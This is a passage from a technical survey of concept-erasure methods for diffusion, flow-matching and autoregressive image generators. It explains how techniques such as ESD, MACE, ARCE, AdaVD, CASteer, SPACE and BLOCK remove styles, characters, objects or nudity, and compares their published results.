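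where c is the encoded name of the target and η sets the strength. The method needs no collection of images. The copy partly denoises some random noise under the target's name, and both networks then make their predictions on the result.

In an example with invented numbers, the original model predicts 1.0 for one entry of the noise when given the empty prompt and 1.4 when given "Van Gogh". At a guidance strength of 7.5, the sampler uses 1.0 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 4.0. With η = 1, ESD trains the copy to predict 0.6 for "Van Gogh". If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 1.0, the sampler now uses 1.0 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2.0, so the name steers the image away from the style as strongly as it used to steer the image toward it.

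The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both on the 4,703 prompts of the benchmark of inappropriate requests. A detector found 646 exposed body parts with the original model, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u. Many of these prompts never name the target, which should favour ESD-u. But the same table lists 182 for UCE, which also edits only cross-attention, so the choice of layers can't fully explain the difference between ESD-x and ESD-u.

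ESD's objective has no term for preserving other concepts, and erasure can damage them severely. When Sun and colleagues used ESD to erase ten celebrities, a face recogniser still identified those celebrities in 9.8% of images, but its success rate with 100 other celebrities fell from 97.5% to 34.9%.

The objective doesn't depend on Stable Diffusion's design. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies the same idea to Flux, which predicts a velocity instead of the noise. It also adds a term that lowers the attention to the word naming the target.

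### MACE: one adapter per concept, merged by formula

MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works in three stages. The first is a closed-form edit for the other words in the prompt, whose embeddings can carry information about the target. If the target is "church", the edit maps "meadow" in "a church in a meadow" to the output "meadow" would have if a more general word replaced "church".

For each target, MACE then trains an adapter, a small low-rank matrix Δ added to an existing weight matrix. A segmentation model marks the target's region in each training image, and the adapter learns to reduce attention from that region to the target's words.

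Simply adding up 100 adapters would apply every one of them to every prompt. MACE instead looks for a single matrix W that behaves like the right adapter for each target:

Σ_i Σ ‖W c − (W₀ + Δ_i) c‖² + λ Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

The inner sum in the first term runs over the embeddings c of target i, p is a preserved embedding, and W₀ is the matrix after the first stage. This is UCE's problem with a different desired output for the targets, and it has the same kind of exact solution.

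Sun and colleagues found that MACE took 200 seconds to erase ten celebrities, after which 1.9% of the images of erased people and 96.7% of the images of others were recognisable. With 100 targets, MACE's scores declined only moderately, while the share of recognisable images of other people fell to 24.2% for ESD. On ten everyday object classes, MACE left the target recognisable in 8.5% of images on average, compared with 18.2% for ESD and 13.5% for UCE. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 97.4% for MACE, 86.8% for ESD and 98.4% for UCE. So training a separate adapter for each target improves erasure and does little harm to other classes when they differ as much as ships and frogs. Cartoon characters are more alike, and with them MACE also changes much besides its target, as a comparison below shows.

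### ARCE: an extra key that draws attention away

Schechter, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, train far less than this. Their method, ARCE, keeps the whole generator frozen and adds one "eraser" token to each attention layer. Training changes only the token's key and a scale factor. They used FLUX.1-dev, a joint-attention generator, but the mechanism relies on the same division between keys and values as in cross-attention. The supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* gives the procedure:

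1. A language model writes ten prompts that contain the target's name, such as "chain saw", and FLUX.1-dev generates an image for each.
2. In every layer, the program records the key and value that belong to the name in "An image of a chain saw". If the name spans several tokens, it averages their values.
3. The eraser token starts with a scaled copy of the target's key. Its value is the target's own value.
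4. Each training step takes one of the ten images, adds noise, and runs the model once without the eraser token and once with it. The loss has three parts: the attention that image regions still pay to the target's name, the change in their attention to the other words, and the error in predicting the image.
5. When a user generates an image, the program swaps the eraser's value for that of a neutral concept. A chain saw becomes a hammer, a church a house and a tench some other fish.

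The eraser carries the target's value during training so that attention can shift to it from the name without changing the image. Suppose a region gives the name a weight a and the eraser a weight b. If both have the value v, the region receives (a + b)v from them. Moving weight from the name to the eraser changes neither this sum nor the image, so the third part of the loss doesn't penalize the move. Once a is close to zero, nearly all the information about the target arrives through the eraser, and swapping the eraser's value replaces that information.

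The key has to take attention from the target without taking it from everything else. Softmax reduces all the old weights in a region by the same factor, so a new key can be selective only between regions. Suppose the scale factor is 3. In a region where the name scores 2 and "forest" scores 0, the eraser scores 6 and takes 98% of the attention, leaving the name with 2%. In a region where the name scores −2, the eraser scores −6 and takes 0.2%, so "forest" keeps its 88%. The eraser is therefore active mainly where the chain saw would have appeared. "Forest" loses nearly all of its 12% in the first region, and the second part of the training loss limits such side effects.

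Schechter and colleagues tested 25 concepts, usually with eight prompts that named the target and two that only described it. In the main experiment, about 14% of the results still counted as showing the erased concept. ARCE also worked when the generator filled in a masked part of an existing picture, but erasure was weaker for small masks. That is plausible, since a small mask leaves most of the target visible and image regions also exchange information with one another.

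The extra tokens are stored separately from the weights, so anyone who controls the code can leave them out. This arrangement also lets an operator choose another replacement without training a new key.

### AdaVD and CARE: removing a direction from the values

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, leave the keys alone and edit the values during generation. They cite earlier work for the view that keys mostly determine where things appear and values what they look like. Their method, AdaVD, computes the target's value v_T in each layer and subtracts from every token's value v the part that points in the same direction:

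v_new = v − δ × (v_T · v / ‖v_T‖²) v_T

With δ = 1, the remainder of v is perpendicular to v_T. When a target's name has several tokens, AdaVD takes v_T from the last one, such as "gogh" in "Van Gogh". The text encoder processes tokens from left to right, so the embedding of "gogh" already contains information about "Van". For several targets, AdaVD removes the subspace that their values span.

Complete removal would also affect tokens that are only slightly related to the target. AdaVD therefore sets δ by applying a smooth threshold to the cosine similarity between v and v_T. This makes δ large when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to zero when they are only weakly related, which leaves the token's value nearly unchanged.

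Without this gate, AdaVD would be a closed-form edit, because removing a fixed direction from every value is the same as multiplying W_v by a fixed matrix. The result would resemble CASE with a single direction to forget. The gate makes the change depend on the prompt, which no fixed matrix can do. In the toy example from the previous section, AdaVD and CASE give the same result, so AdaVD deletes the neighbour along with the target.

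CARE tries to protect such neighbours. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that v_T mixes what is specific to the target with what it shares with related concepts. Snoopy's value, for instance, also contains things that Snoopy has in common with other cartoon characters. CARE takes the values of a few concepts to keep, puts them in the rows of a matrix B, and computes a new direction

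d = ((1/M) BᵀB + γI)⁻¹ v_T

where M is the number of kept concepts. The inverse shrinks those components of v_T along which the kept concepts have large values. CARE then subtracts from each value its component along d, with the same gate as AdaVD. A very large γ makes d parallel to v_T and gives AdaVD back. As γ approaches zero, d contains only the part of v_T that lies outside the span of the kept concepts, so their values stay exactly as they were.

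In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the first coordinate stands for the general look of a cartoon and the second for Snoopy in particular. The example has one kept character, a γ of 0.5 and a fully open gate.

| Value | Before | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Kept character | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.3) |

AdaVD removes Snoopy entirely but damages the other character. CARE keeps some of Snoopy's cartoon look but little that is specific to him, and it changes the other character much less.

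Upman and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and took the other methods' scores from the AdaVD evaluation. In the table below, the CLIP score measures how much of Snoopy remains, and the FID measures how much images of Mickey Mouse have changed. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.5 | – |
| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 |
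| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 |

AdaVD changes Mickey far less than MACE does, and CARE changes him slightly less than AdaVD. FID measures any change in the images, so a score of 118 doesn't necessarily mean that Mickey is unrecognisable. The three methods erase Snoopy about equally well, with CARE ahead by about one point. CARE erased less effectively with two targets at once. When the researchers erased both Snoopy and Mickey, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 22.6 with CARE and to 19.9 with AdaVD. However, CARE changed other characters less than AdaVD did in this test.

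### CASteer: changing the output of the layer

CASteer acts one stage later, after the attention weights have mixed the values and an output matrix has transformed the result. Gaintseva and colleagues generate pairs of images from prompts that differ only in the target, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). They record the cross-attention outputs, average them over image regions and prompts, and take the difference. They then scale this difference to length one to get the steering vector s for that layer and step. Fifty pairs are enough to compute the vectors for a character.

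During generation, each region's output o becomes

o_new = o − β (s · o) s

The product s · o estimates how much of the target a region contains, so the correction is strong where Snoopy is forming and weak elsewhere. This weighting is essential. With a fixed subtraction of strength 2 instead, the CLIP score for Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell only from 78.5 to 72.7, while the weighted version brought it down to 45.8. (These scores use a different scale from the ones for CARE.)

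At β = 1 the formula deletes the component along s. The researchers use β = 2, which reverses the component's sign and keeps the length of o unchanged. In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, the count of exposed body parts on the benchmark fell from 282 to 86 with β = 1 and to 27 with β = 2. In regions where s · o is already negative, however, reversal makes it positive, which introduces the target where it was absent. A second version of CASteer therefore skips those regions. In SANA, another generator, raising β from 2 to 4 increased the count from 9 to 21 when those regions were not skipped, but left it at 2 when they were.

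On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that skips such regions reduced the count from 646 to 7, far below the counts for ESD-x and MACE. It was less precise with neighbouring characters than SPM, an adapter method. After Snoopy was erased, images of Mickey Mouse had an FID of about 90, compared with 22 for SPM, though SPM also left much more of Snoopy.

CASteer can also be made a permanent edit to the model. If one steering vector serves all the steps, the version without skipping multiplies every output by the same matrix. An operator can merge that matrix into the layer's output weights, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

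### What a change to a key or a value does

ARCE's training changes a key, AdaVD and CARE change values, and CASteer changes the output. In the earlier example, a region scores 2 for "church" and 0 for "meadow", so it gives "church" 88% of its attention. If an edit to the key lowers the score for "church" to −2, the word gets 12%, but its value is unchanged, so the region receives a smaller amount of the same information. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and getting below 1% would take a score of about −4.6. Another region may also have a query that fits the new key, and it would then receive the value for "church" at close to full strength.

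The attention that "church" lost goes to "meadow". If the encoder has put some information about the church into the embedding of "meadow", part of the church comes back through that embedding.

An edit to the value leaves the 88% in place and changes what the region receives. Considering only one layer at one step, as this arithmetic does, values seem the natural place for erasure. But a change in attention early on affects everything that forms later. Hertz and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and used the values of a new prompt for a car, and the result was a bicycle.

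Key edits can also fail because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If an edit moves the keys of all the tokens by the same vector, every score in a region changes by the same amount and the attention weights stay the same. The same shift applied to the values would change the output. A nearly uniform shift of the keys could happen in practice, because every position after the target's name, including the padding at the end of a short prompt, can carry information about the target.

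### Tests that edit one or the other

Experiments on TRELLIS, a 3D object generator, separate the effects of keys and values most clearly. Dziekan and colleagues ran each of their three editors on it, changing only the keys, only the values, or both. The table gives their combined score for forgetting and preservation, averaged over 15 shapes, materials and objects.

| Editor | Keys only | Values only | Both |
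|---|---|---|---|
| STAGE | 5.2 | 50.7 | 60.1 |
| OCE | 7.4 | 36.9 | 37.6 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 26.5 | 37.2 |

Editing the keys alone erased almost nothing with any of the three editors, so the result isn't peculiar to one formula. But keys still matter in TRELLIS. Adding a key edit to a value edit raised UCE's score by 10.7 points and STAGE's by 9.4, more than either editor scored with keys alone. A likely reason is that, with both changed, the model treats the target's word as the anchor both when it allocates attention and when it passes on information.

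The comparison is limited because the table uses each editor's default settings, and a key edit may need a different strength from a value edit. For OCE, the researchers also tried their best settings, and value edits still did far better than key edits.

Gaintseva and colleagues found that the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 74.3 to 62.8 when they steered the keys and values together, and to 48.7 when they steered the output. Steering the output also changed images of Mickey more, with an FID of 68.5 compared with 43.5 for keys and values. They label this test Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 74.3 is their SDXL baseline, and the other figures fit SDXL too.

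It is unclear from these numbers whether the output is a better place to intervene or the same β has a stronger effect there. Another experiment in the paper helps distinguish the two explanations. When the researchers steered the output in only the last 36 layers of SDXL, Mickey's FID was 44.0, almost the same as for keys and values, and Snoopy's score was 57.2. At nearly equal damage to the neighbour, Mickey, the advantage of steering the output shrinks from 14 points to under 6. The researchers changed the keys and values together, so the test doesn't show which of them produced the effect.

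*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) compares erasure methods on prompts that name the target, and finds that attention scatters over irrelevant parts of the image when erasure fails and stays concentrated when it succeeds. RECE did well on both measures. This does not support editing keys, because the finding is a correlation across methods, and editing the values also changes attention by altering the image from which later layers compute their queries.

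### Scaling, rotating and taking apart the matrices

In the cat experiment that motivated OCE, Sun and colleagues halved or rotated both the key and value matrices, so the experiment compares changes in size with changes in direction but does not separate the effects of keys and values. Halving may do so little because it weakens the signal to the image region without changing its direction. For example, halving the keys turns attention scores of 2 and 0 into 1 and 0, which lowers the first token's share of attention from 88% to 73%. Rotation turns the values in directions that the following output matrix treats differently, and it also changes how well each key matches the queries.

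The researchers also tried rotating each column of the matrix independently. That degraded the whole image, which supports their decision to rotate all columns together. They show only example pictures for a single concept, without measurements, so the result works better as motivation for OCE than as evidence of a general rule.

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provide more detailed evidence that values carry a concept. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which do the same kind of calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices. For each head, the researchers multiply the value matrix by the output matrix. The product, which they call the output-value circuit, maps a text embedding to what the head adds to the image features. A singular value decomposition splits this circuit into components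 that each map one direction in the text embedding to one direction in the output.

To find the components for Van Gogh's style, they compare prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". A component's score is its singular value times the difference between the two embeddings along its input direction:

score_i = σ_i × (c_concept · u_i − c_base · u_i)

They rank the components of all heads by the size of this score and scale the top ones up or down. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, zeroing the top 15–20% removed nudity from the images, and zeroing more than 30% began to damage overall quality. When they generated images from the selected components alone, the components for Van Gogh and Picasso produced patterns typical of the style without a scene. Those for nudity produced whole human figures, which suggests that such content is harder to separate from its surroundings than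 a style is.

The components for different concepts overlapped only partly, but those for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped more. This fits the unintended damage that value edits do to related styles.

Bae and colleagues set the top 20% of the nudity components in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero. On the benchmark of inappropriate requests, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2%, which was better than UCE's 8.1%. On one set of adversarial prompts, it fell from 97.9% to 41.1%, which was worse than UCE's 22.1%.

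Bae and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the selected components contribute to the concept, but weaker evidence that the keys don't. They argue that the keys and queries only allocate attention and that all translation from text to visual features happens on the value side. This correctly describes one layer's formula. But they didn't make a matching intervention on the keys, so the experiments don't measure how much an image depends on that allocation.

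### Why OCE can work by editing keys

OCE seems to contradict this, because the original method edits the keys. Sun and colleagues use one symbol for both matrices in the main text, but their implementation notes specify W_k for all tasks. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that edit reduced the share of images in which a classifier found the erased object from 98.6% to 2.7%, averaged over ten classes, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 98.6%. Changing only the keys was therefore enough to suppress these objects.

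This doesn't strictly conflict with the low scores for key edits on TRELLIS, because Dziekan and colleagues used a different model and a different version of OCE. Their version had no list of neighbouring concepts, used captions of three-dimensional objects for its general preservation term, and included an additional penalty. Their scoring was also stricter in one respect, because for the image-based evaluators a target counted as present if it was recognisable from any of four viewpoints. Any of these differences might explain the low scores. The cancellation in softmax is a less convincing explanation, since both generators use a CLIP text encoder and it could occur in either.

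Sun and colleagues showed that erasure doesn't always require changing the values. But they didn't report a version that edits only W_v, so their results don't show that keys are the better choice, even in Stable Diffusion.

A key edit should also have a different effect from the substitution UCE is designed to make. If W_v stays the same, the edit changes only which regions attend to the target's name and doesn't replace the target's value with the anchor's. This may be why the choice of anchor mattered so little for the 100 celebrities, where "car" worked almost as well as "celebrity". Without that substitution, OCE is also a doubtful choice for anyone who needs a particular replacement to appear.

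### How far a test on one model reaches

An ablation on a single model shows whether a particular edit, at a particular strength, suppressed the target in that model. Even within one generator, the result can depend on the kind of concept. TRELLIS first builds an object's structure and then its appearance. STAGE scored 77.7 for shapes when Dziekan and colleagues edited only the structural part, and 0.0 when they edited only the appearance part. For materials, editing only the appearance part worked better, scoring 56.4 against 31.4 for the structural part. Testing only shapes might have suggested that the appearance part has no role in erasure.

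CASteer's results vary with depth in a similar way. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style as completely as steering all of them, and changed other artists' styles less. But it removed Snoopy less completely, with a CLIP score of 57.2 compared with 48.7 when all layers were steered. Steering late layers seems to be enough to remove a style but not a character, so averaging the results for both would hide the difference.

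A fair comparison of keys and values would use the same generator and targets for both, include styles as well as objects, and adjust the strength of each intervention until both damage neighbouring concepts equally. Dziekan and colleagues come closest, but they cover only three-dimensional objects and do not match the damage. For Stable Diffusion, Sun and colleagues report erasure through the keys, Wang and colleagues through the values, and Gaintseva and colleagues through both, each with a different formula.

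Even a perfect comparison would measure where an intervention takes effect, not where the model stores a concept. For example, OCE's edit changes neither the text encoder nor W_v, so the edited model still computes the same value for an erased celebrity's name as the original did.

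## Erasure in newer image generators

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the prompt affects the image only through W_k and W_v. Newer generators differ in several ways, and in some of them the prompt also affects the image through other weights, which an edit to W_k and W_v leaves unchanged.

### How the prompt enters newer models

SDXL keeps separate cross-attention, but its key and value matrices hold 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Novello and Tonello's *EMPTY SPACE* (2026). They suspect a concept's information is spread so thinly over SDXL's weights that the usual small correction no longer removes it.

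Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use joint attention, so after the first layer the matrices no longer receive the fixed embeddings that UCE's formula uses. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) explain that both models also compress the whole prompt into one pooled vector, pass it through a small network and use the result to adjust activations throughout the generator. This second route bypasses the keys and values, and they found they had to intervene there too.

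Flux's first blocks have separate matrices for text and image, but its later, single-stream blocks use the same matrices for both. Changing W_v in a single-stream block therefore also changes what image regions pass to one another. Some generators have only single-stream blocks. Z-Erase, a fine-tuning method for these generators, is designed to separate the effects on text from those on the image.

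The text encoder also affects erasure. T5, the main encoder in Flux, lets every token exchange information with every other, while in CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each token receives information only from earlier ones. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images by setting the values of the prompt's word tokens to zero. In Flux, zeroing either the word tokens or the end-of-text tokens didn't reliably remove him, so an edit aimed at one token can miss much of the concept.

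Among autoregressive generators, Infinity and Switti-AR have cross-attention to a fixed text encoding, so UCE works on them with little adaptation. Others, such as Liquid, put text and image tokens into one sequence and have no cross-attention.

### The same methods on old and new models

Zhou and colleagues ran several methods on four generators, using the nudity detector and the benchmark of inappropriate requests from earlier comparisons. The table shows how much each method reduced detections compared with the unedited version of the same generator. SAFREE is a run-time method that moves the prompt's embeddings away from unwanted directions.

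| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 86% | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| RECE | 90% | 67% | 69% | – |
| ESD | 80% | 18% | 45% | – |
| SAFREE | 86% | 64% | 77% | 37% |
| AdaVD | 77% | 37% | 79% | 30% |
| Uni-AdaVD | 94% | 68% | 83% | 64% |

Every method removes less of the concept on the newer models, except AdaVD on Stable Diffusion 3. The ranking of the methods carries over better than the size of their effect. On Flux, the ranking is nearly the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, except that ESD drops to last place. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, AdaVD rises from last place to second. A good score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore some reason to try a method on a newer model, but it is a poor predictor of how much of the concept will remain.

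The decline isn't simply a result of joint attention. UCE does worst on Switti-AR, where the text encoding stays fixed as its formula assumes. (The unedited Switti-AR produced only 86 detections, so its percentages are the least certain.)

Published results differ on how much UCE damages Flux's handling of everyday captions. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from the developers of EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method for Flux. In these, UCE reduced the count of exposed body parts on Flux from 605 to 173, or by 71%, the same reduction Gong and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score on everyday captions hardly changed on the older model, but on Flux it fell from 30.9 to 24.6. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests of UCE on Flux, it fell only from 26.8 to 26.1. The two groups may have tested rather different edits, because applying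 UCE to Flux requires choosing which matrices to edit and how strongly.

All these comparisons come from researchers presenting their own methods, which they had more reason to tune than the rival ones. The bias has limits, since Zhou and colleagues also report that EraseAnything removed concepts more effectively than Uni-AdaVD, with reductions of 73% on Flux and 89% on Stable Diffusion 3.

### SPACE: pruning the matrices of SDXL

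Novello and Tonello's method, SPACE, keeps UCE's objective and adds a penalty on the absolute size of every entry in the matrix:

UCE's objective + λ Σ |w_ij|

UCE penalises the squares of the changes, which favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. A penalty on absolute size instead pushes entries all the way to zero. The new term has a kink at zero, so no single formula gives the answer. The program repeats two operations, usually 1,000 times:

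1. It moves the matrix a small step in the direction that lowers UCE's objective.
2. It pulls every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets entries smaller than that amount to exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, an entry of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of −0.05 becomes 0.

Carrying some momentum from each round to the next speeds this up, and the whole edit takes less than two minutes on SDXL. At the end, 80–90% of the entries are zero, and the edited matrices compress to 188 MB instead of 630 MB. This helps when storing many edited versions, but running the model takes as much memory as before.

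When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh's style from SDXL, they used CLIP to check whether images still showed the requested style.

| Model | Van Gogh (target) | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 100% | 74% |

SPACE removes more of Van Gogh than UCE does, but it still leaves most of his images recognisable. It also damages Picasso, who was not a target, more than Van Gogh. When the researchers erased Monet along with Van Gogh, Picasso recovered to 92%, so the effect on artists who aren't targets is hard to predict.

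Damage of this kind is likely because the penalty applies to the weights themselves rather than to changes in them, so SPACE prunes the matrices that every prompt passes through. The researchers showed that the penalty accounts for the difference from UCE. Without it, 1,000 rounds gave images much like UCE's, because the objective is then the same as UCE's and has only one minimum. Strengthening UCE's erasure term didn't help either, and gradually made images stop matching their prompts. But these tests don't show how much of the effect is specific to Van Gogh. Pruning the same share of the weights without naming a target would help answer that.

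The evidence that closed-form edits weaken on larger models is also mixed. UCE did little to Van Gogh's style on SDXL, but for nudity the paper's figures imply similar reductions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (41%) and SDXL (39%). RECE's reduction fell from 74% to 62%. Of the 61 nude images SDXL originally produced, 37 remained after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. However, SPACE used a more specific target phrase, which worked best for it on SDXL, while UCE used the general one because the specific phrase made its results worse.

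### BLOCK: replacing the layer in front of the generator

Kumar and colleagues avoid the attention layers. Between the text encoder and the generator there is a layer that converts text embeddings to the size the generator uses. At this point the vectors still depend only on the prompt, as they do in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention. The method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output by way of a large set of features:

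z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is a text embedding and z has 16 times as many entries. TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets the others to zero, so each token activates only a few features. Training uses only text and doesn't run the image generator. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, a second transcoder replaces the network that handles the pooled vector.

To erase "Van Gogh", the program finds the features that the name's tokens activate. It pairs each with a feature that an empty token activates, then rewrites the columns of W_dec so that the name produces the empty token's output. The generator then receives almost nothing in place of the name. Other words that share some of these features will change too, so the training is designed to give different concepts different features.

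Kumar and colleagues compared BLOCK with UCE and LocoEdit, which applies a closed-form edit only to the layers that matter most for the target. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to name the style or object in each image. Each cell below shows how often LLaVA recognised an erased style, then an erased object. The first column gives the rates before any edit.

| Generator | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
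|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% / 94.3% | 58.5% / 62.1% | 38.2% / 15.6% | 30.4% / 32.0% |
| Flux | 31.8% / 95.3% | 33.6% / 64.3% | 32.6% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% / 95.6% | 18.7% / 14.3% | 31.4% / 27.5% | 13.2% / 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% / 96.4% | 19.9% / 11.3% | 23.3% / 24.7% | 14.6% / 9.8% |

The paper's main results need to be compared with the unedited rates because they count every unrecognised image as a successful removal. On Flux, UCE scores 67.4% for styles, but the unedited model would score about 68%. UCE therefore had no visible effect on styles there, although it removed most objects. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that using UCE to erase Van Gogh from Flux lowered the CLIP score for his style only from 24.5 to 24.1.

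BLOCK has the lowest rate in every case except objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE removes far more. BLOCK does less harm than UCE to the objects that should remain. After BLOCK, LLaVA recognised 93.0% of them in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 96.6% in Flux, compared with about 82% in both after UCE.

LocoEdit does poorly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux and much better on Infinity. Its usual way of locating the important layers assumes fixed text embeddings, which only Infinity has. For the other two models, Kumar and colleagues substituted a test that finds the three layers most important to everyday captions, which may not be the ones that matter for the target concept. The low scores may reflect this substitute test as much as LocoEdit itself. Fixed embeddings don't guarantee a better edit, since UCE removes objects better from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which use joint attention,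 than from Infinity.

The researchers also removed up to ten concepts one after another, combining removal and preservation into a single score out of 100. For objects, LocoEdit lost more than 30 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B, and on Flux both LocoEdit and UCE lost about 15 to 20. BLOCK declined only gradually and stayed above 70 on every model. Each new UCE edit starts from weights that the previous ones have altered, so errors accumulate. An operator who still has the original weights can avoid part of this problem by recomputing one joint edit, which takes about a second. With BLOCK, ten separate removals redirect the same features as one joint removal. UCE and LocoEdit did better in the joint test than in sequence, but BLOCK still scored higher than both.

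BLOCK's effectiveness depends on the transcoder's training data. With a transcoder trained on five styles, BLOCK made 71.2% of images in those styles unrecognisable on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 52.6% of images in five new styles. Without any erasure, the figure would be about 38%. Training the transcoder takes about 100 minutes for this model, and each later removal takes about a second.

### Changing the values or the velocity at run time

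AdaVD subtracts the target's direction from the values, and Uni-AdaVD adapts this method to other generators. For T5, it represents the target by the average of all its tokens instead of only the last. It also sets a separate similarity threshold for each layer. On Flux, it changes only the text values, only in the blocks with separate matrices, and only in the first six of 30 steps. Starting after the sixth step didn't reliably remove the target.

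The CLIP score for Snoopy on Flux fell from 28.1 to 25.0 with a single threshold for all layers, and to 20.1 with separate thresholds, which also changed images of dogs much less. The principle of AdaVD therefore transfers to Flux, but a threshold shared by all layers doesn't work well.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the same operation on the keys, so the evidence on keys and values now comes from an image generator as well as TRELLIS. FID measures how much images of other animals changed.

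| Text vectors changed | Snoopy, CLIP score | Dogs, FID | Cats, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | – | – |
| Keys | 27.1 | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| Values | 20.1 | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| Both | 20.0 | 78.2 | 88.4 |

Changing the keys removed less of Snoopy and did more damage, so a stronger key edit is unlikely to close the gap. This counts against deleting a direction from the keys, but not against using keys at all, because ARCE suppresses concepts on Flux with a key trained to do so. Changing the image regions' own values was far worse, with an FID of 162 for dogs.

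Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) doesn't touch attention. Flux is a flow-matching model. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move to become a picture. DVE computes this velocity for the user's prompt, for the target and for an anchor. The difference

Δv = v_anchor − v_target

points away from the target and towards the anchor. The program then measures how far the user's velocity v points along it:

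s = v · Δv / ‖Δv‖

A strongly negative s means the image is heading towards the target. If s is below a threshold τ, DVE adds a correction of length γ(τ − s) in the direction of Δv. Zhang and colleagues used τ = −15 and γ = 3. A velocity with s = −20 receives a correction of length 15, which raises s to −5, while a velocity with s = −10 is unchanged.

On Flux, DVE reduced the count of exposed body parts from 605 to 146, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 30.9 to 30.0. Adding Δv at every step, without the threshold on s, reduced the count to 22 but also lowered the CLIP score to 24.8. DVE's extra predictions raise the time per image from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first eight of 28 steps takes 8.6 seconds and leaves a count of 212.

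Its test on artists' styles is much less informative. The classifier's top prediction was never Van Gogh, even for unedited Flux, so erasure could not lower that rate. Van Gogh was among the top five predictions for 22% of the original images and for 10% after either DVE or EraseAnything. Together with LLaVA's 31.8%, this suggests that Flux often fails to produce a requested style in a form that classifiers recognise. A low detection rate after erasure means little for such a model unless the unedited rate is also reported.

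### Generators that predict image tokens

Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro choose each image token according to the prompt and the image tokens before it. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, apply ESD's reversed guidance to these choices. At each position the frozen original model gives every possible token a score, or logit. Their method, Obliviate, computes a target score

z_target = z(empty) − η [z(concept) − z(empty)]

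and trains low-rank adapters throughout the transformer to match the probabilities that follow from it.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that continues a logo and one that doesn't. When the prompt includes the concept, they score 2 and 1, so the logo token has a 73% probability. With an empty prompt, both score 1. For η = 2, the target scores are −1 and 1, which lowers the logo token's probability to 12%.

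Copying ESD directly didn't work. If the model generates one image with the concept and another with an empty prompt, the two sequences soon differ so much that comparing their scores position by position makes little sense. Training on these comparisons ruined the model's images before it removed the concept. Obliviate therefore generates one sequence with the concept and computes both sets of scores along it. It also trains on every position at once, since training on single positions had no visible effect in the first 40 steps. Obliviate matches whole probability distributions because many different tokens can continue an image equally well. Training Liquid on single best tokens instead raised its FID from 14.2 to 23.2, while Obliviate raised it to 15.4.

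Obliviate is very effective on a compact visual target such as the Coca-Cola logo. In a vote of three vision-language models, the share of images with a visible logo fell after erasure from 94.6% to 5.2% for Liquid, from 98.7% to 4.1% for Emu3-Gen, and from 87.8% to 0.2% for Janus-Pro. These results depend heavily on how the operator describes the target. When the researchers described the logo's lettering and colours at length instead of naming it, the logo remained in 91.2% of Emu3-Gen's images. For nudity, the longer description worked better.

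Obliviate scored best at erasing Van Gogh's style on Liquid and Janus-Pro, but ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on Emu3-Gen. This fine-tuning baseline trains the model to generate, for a prompt containing the concept, the image it would have generated for the same prompt without the concept.

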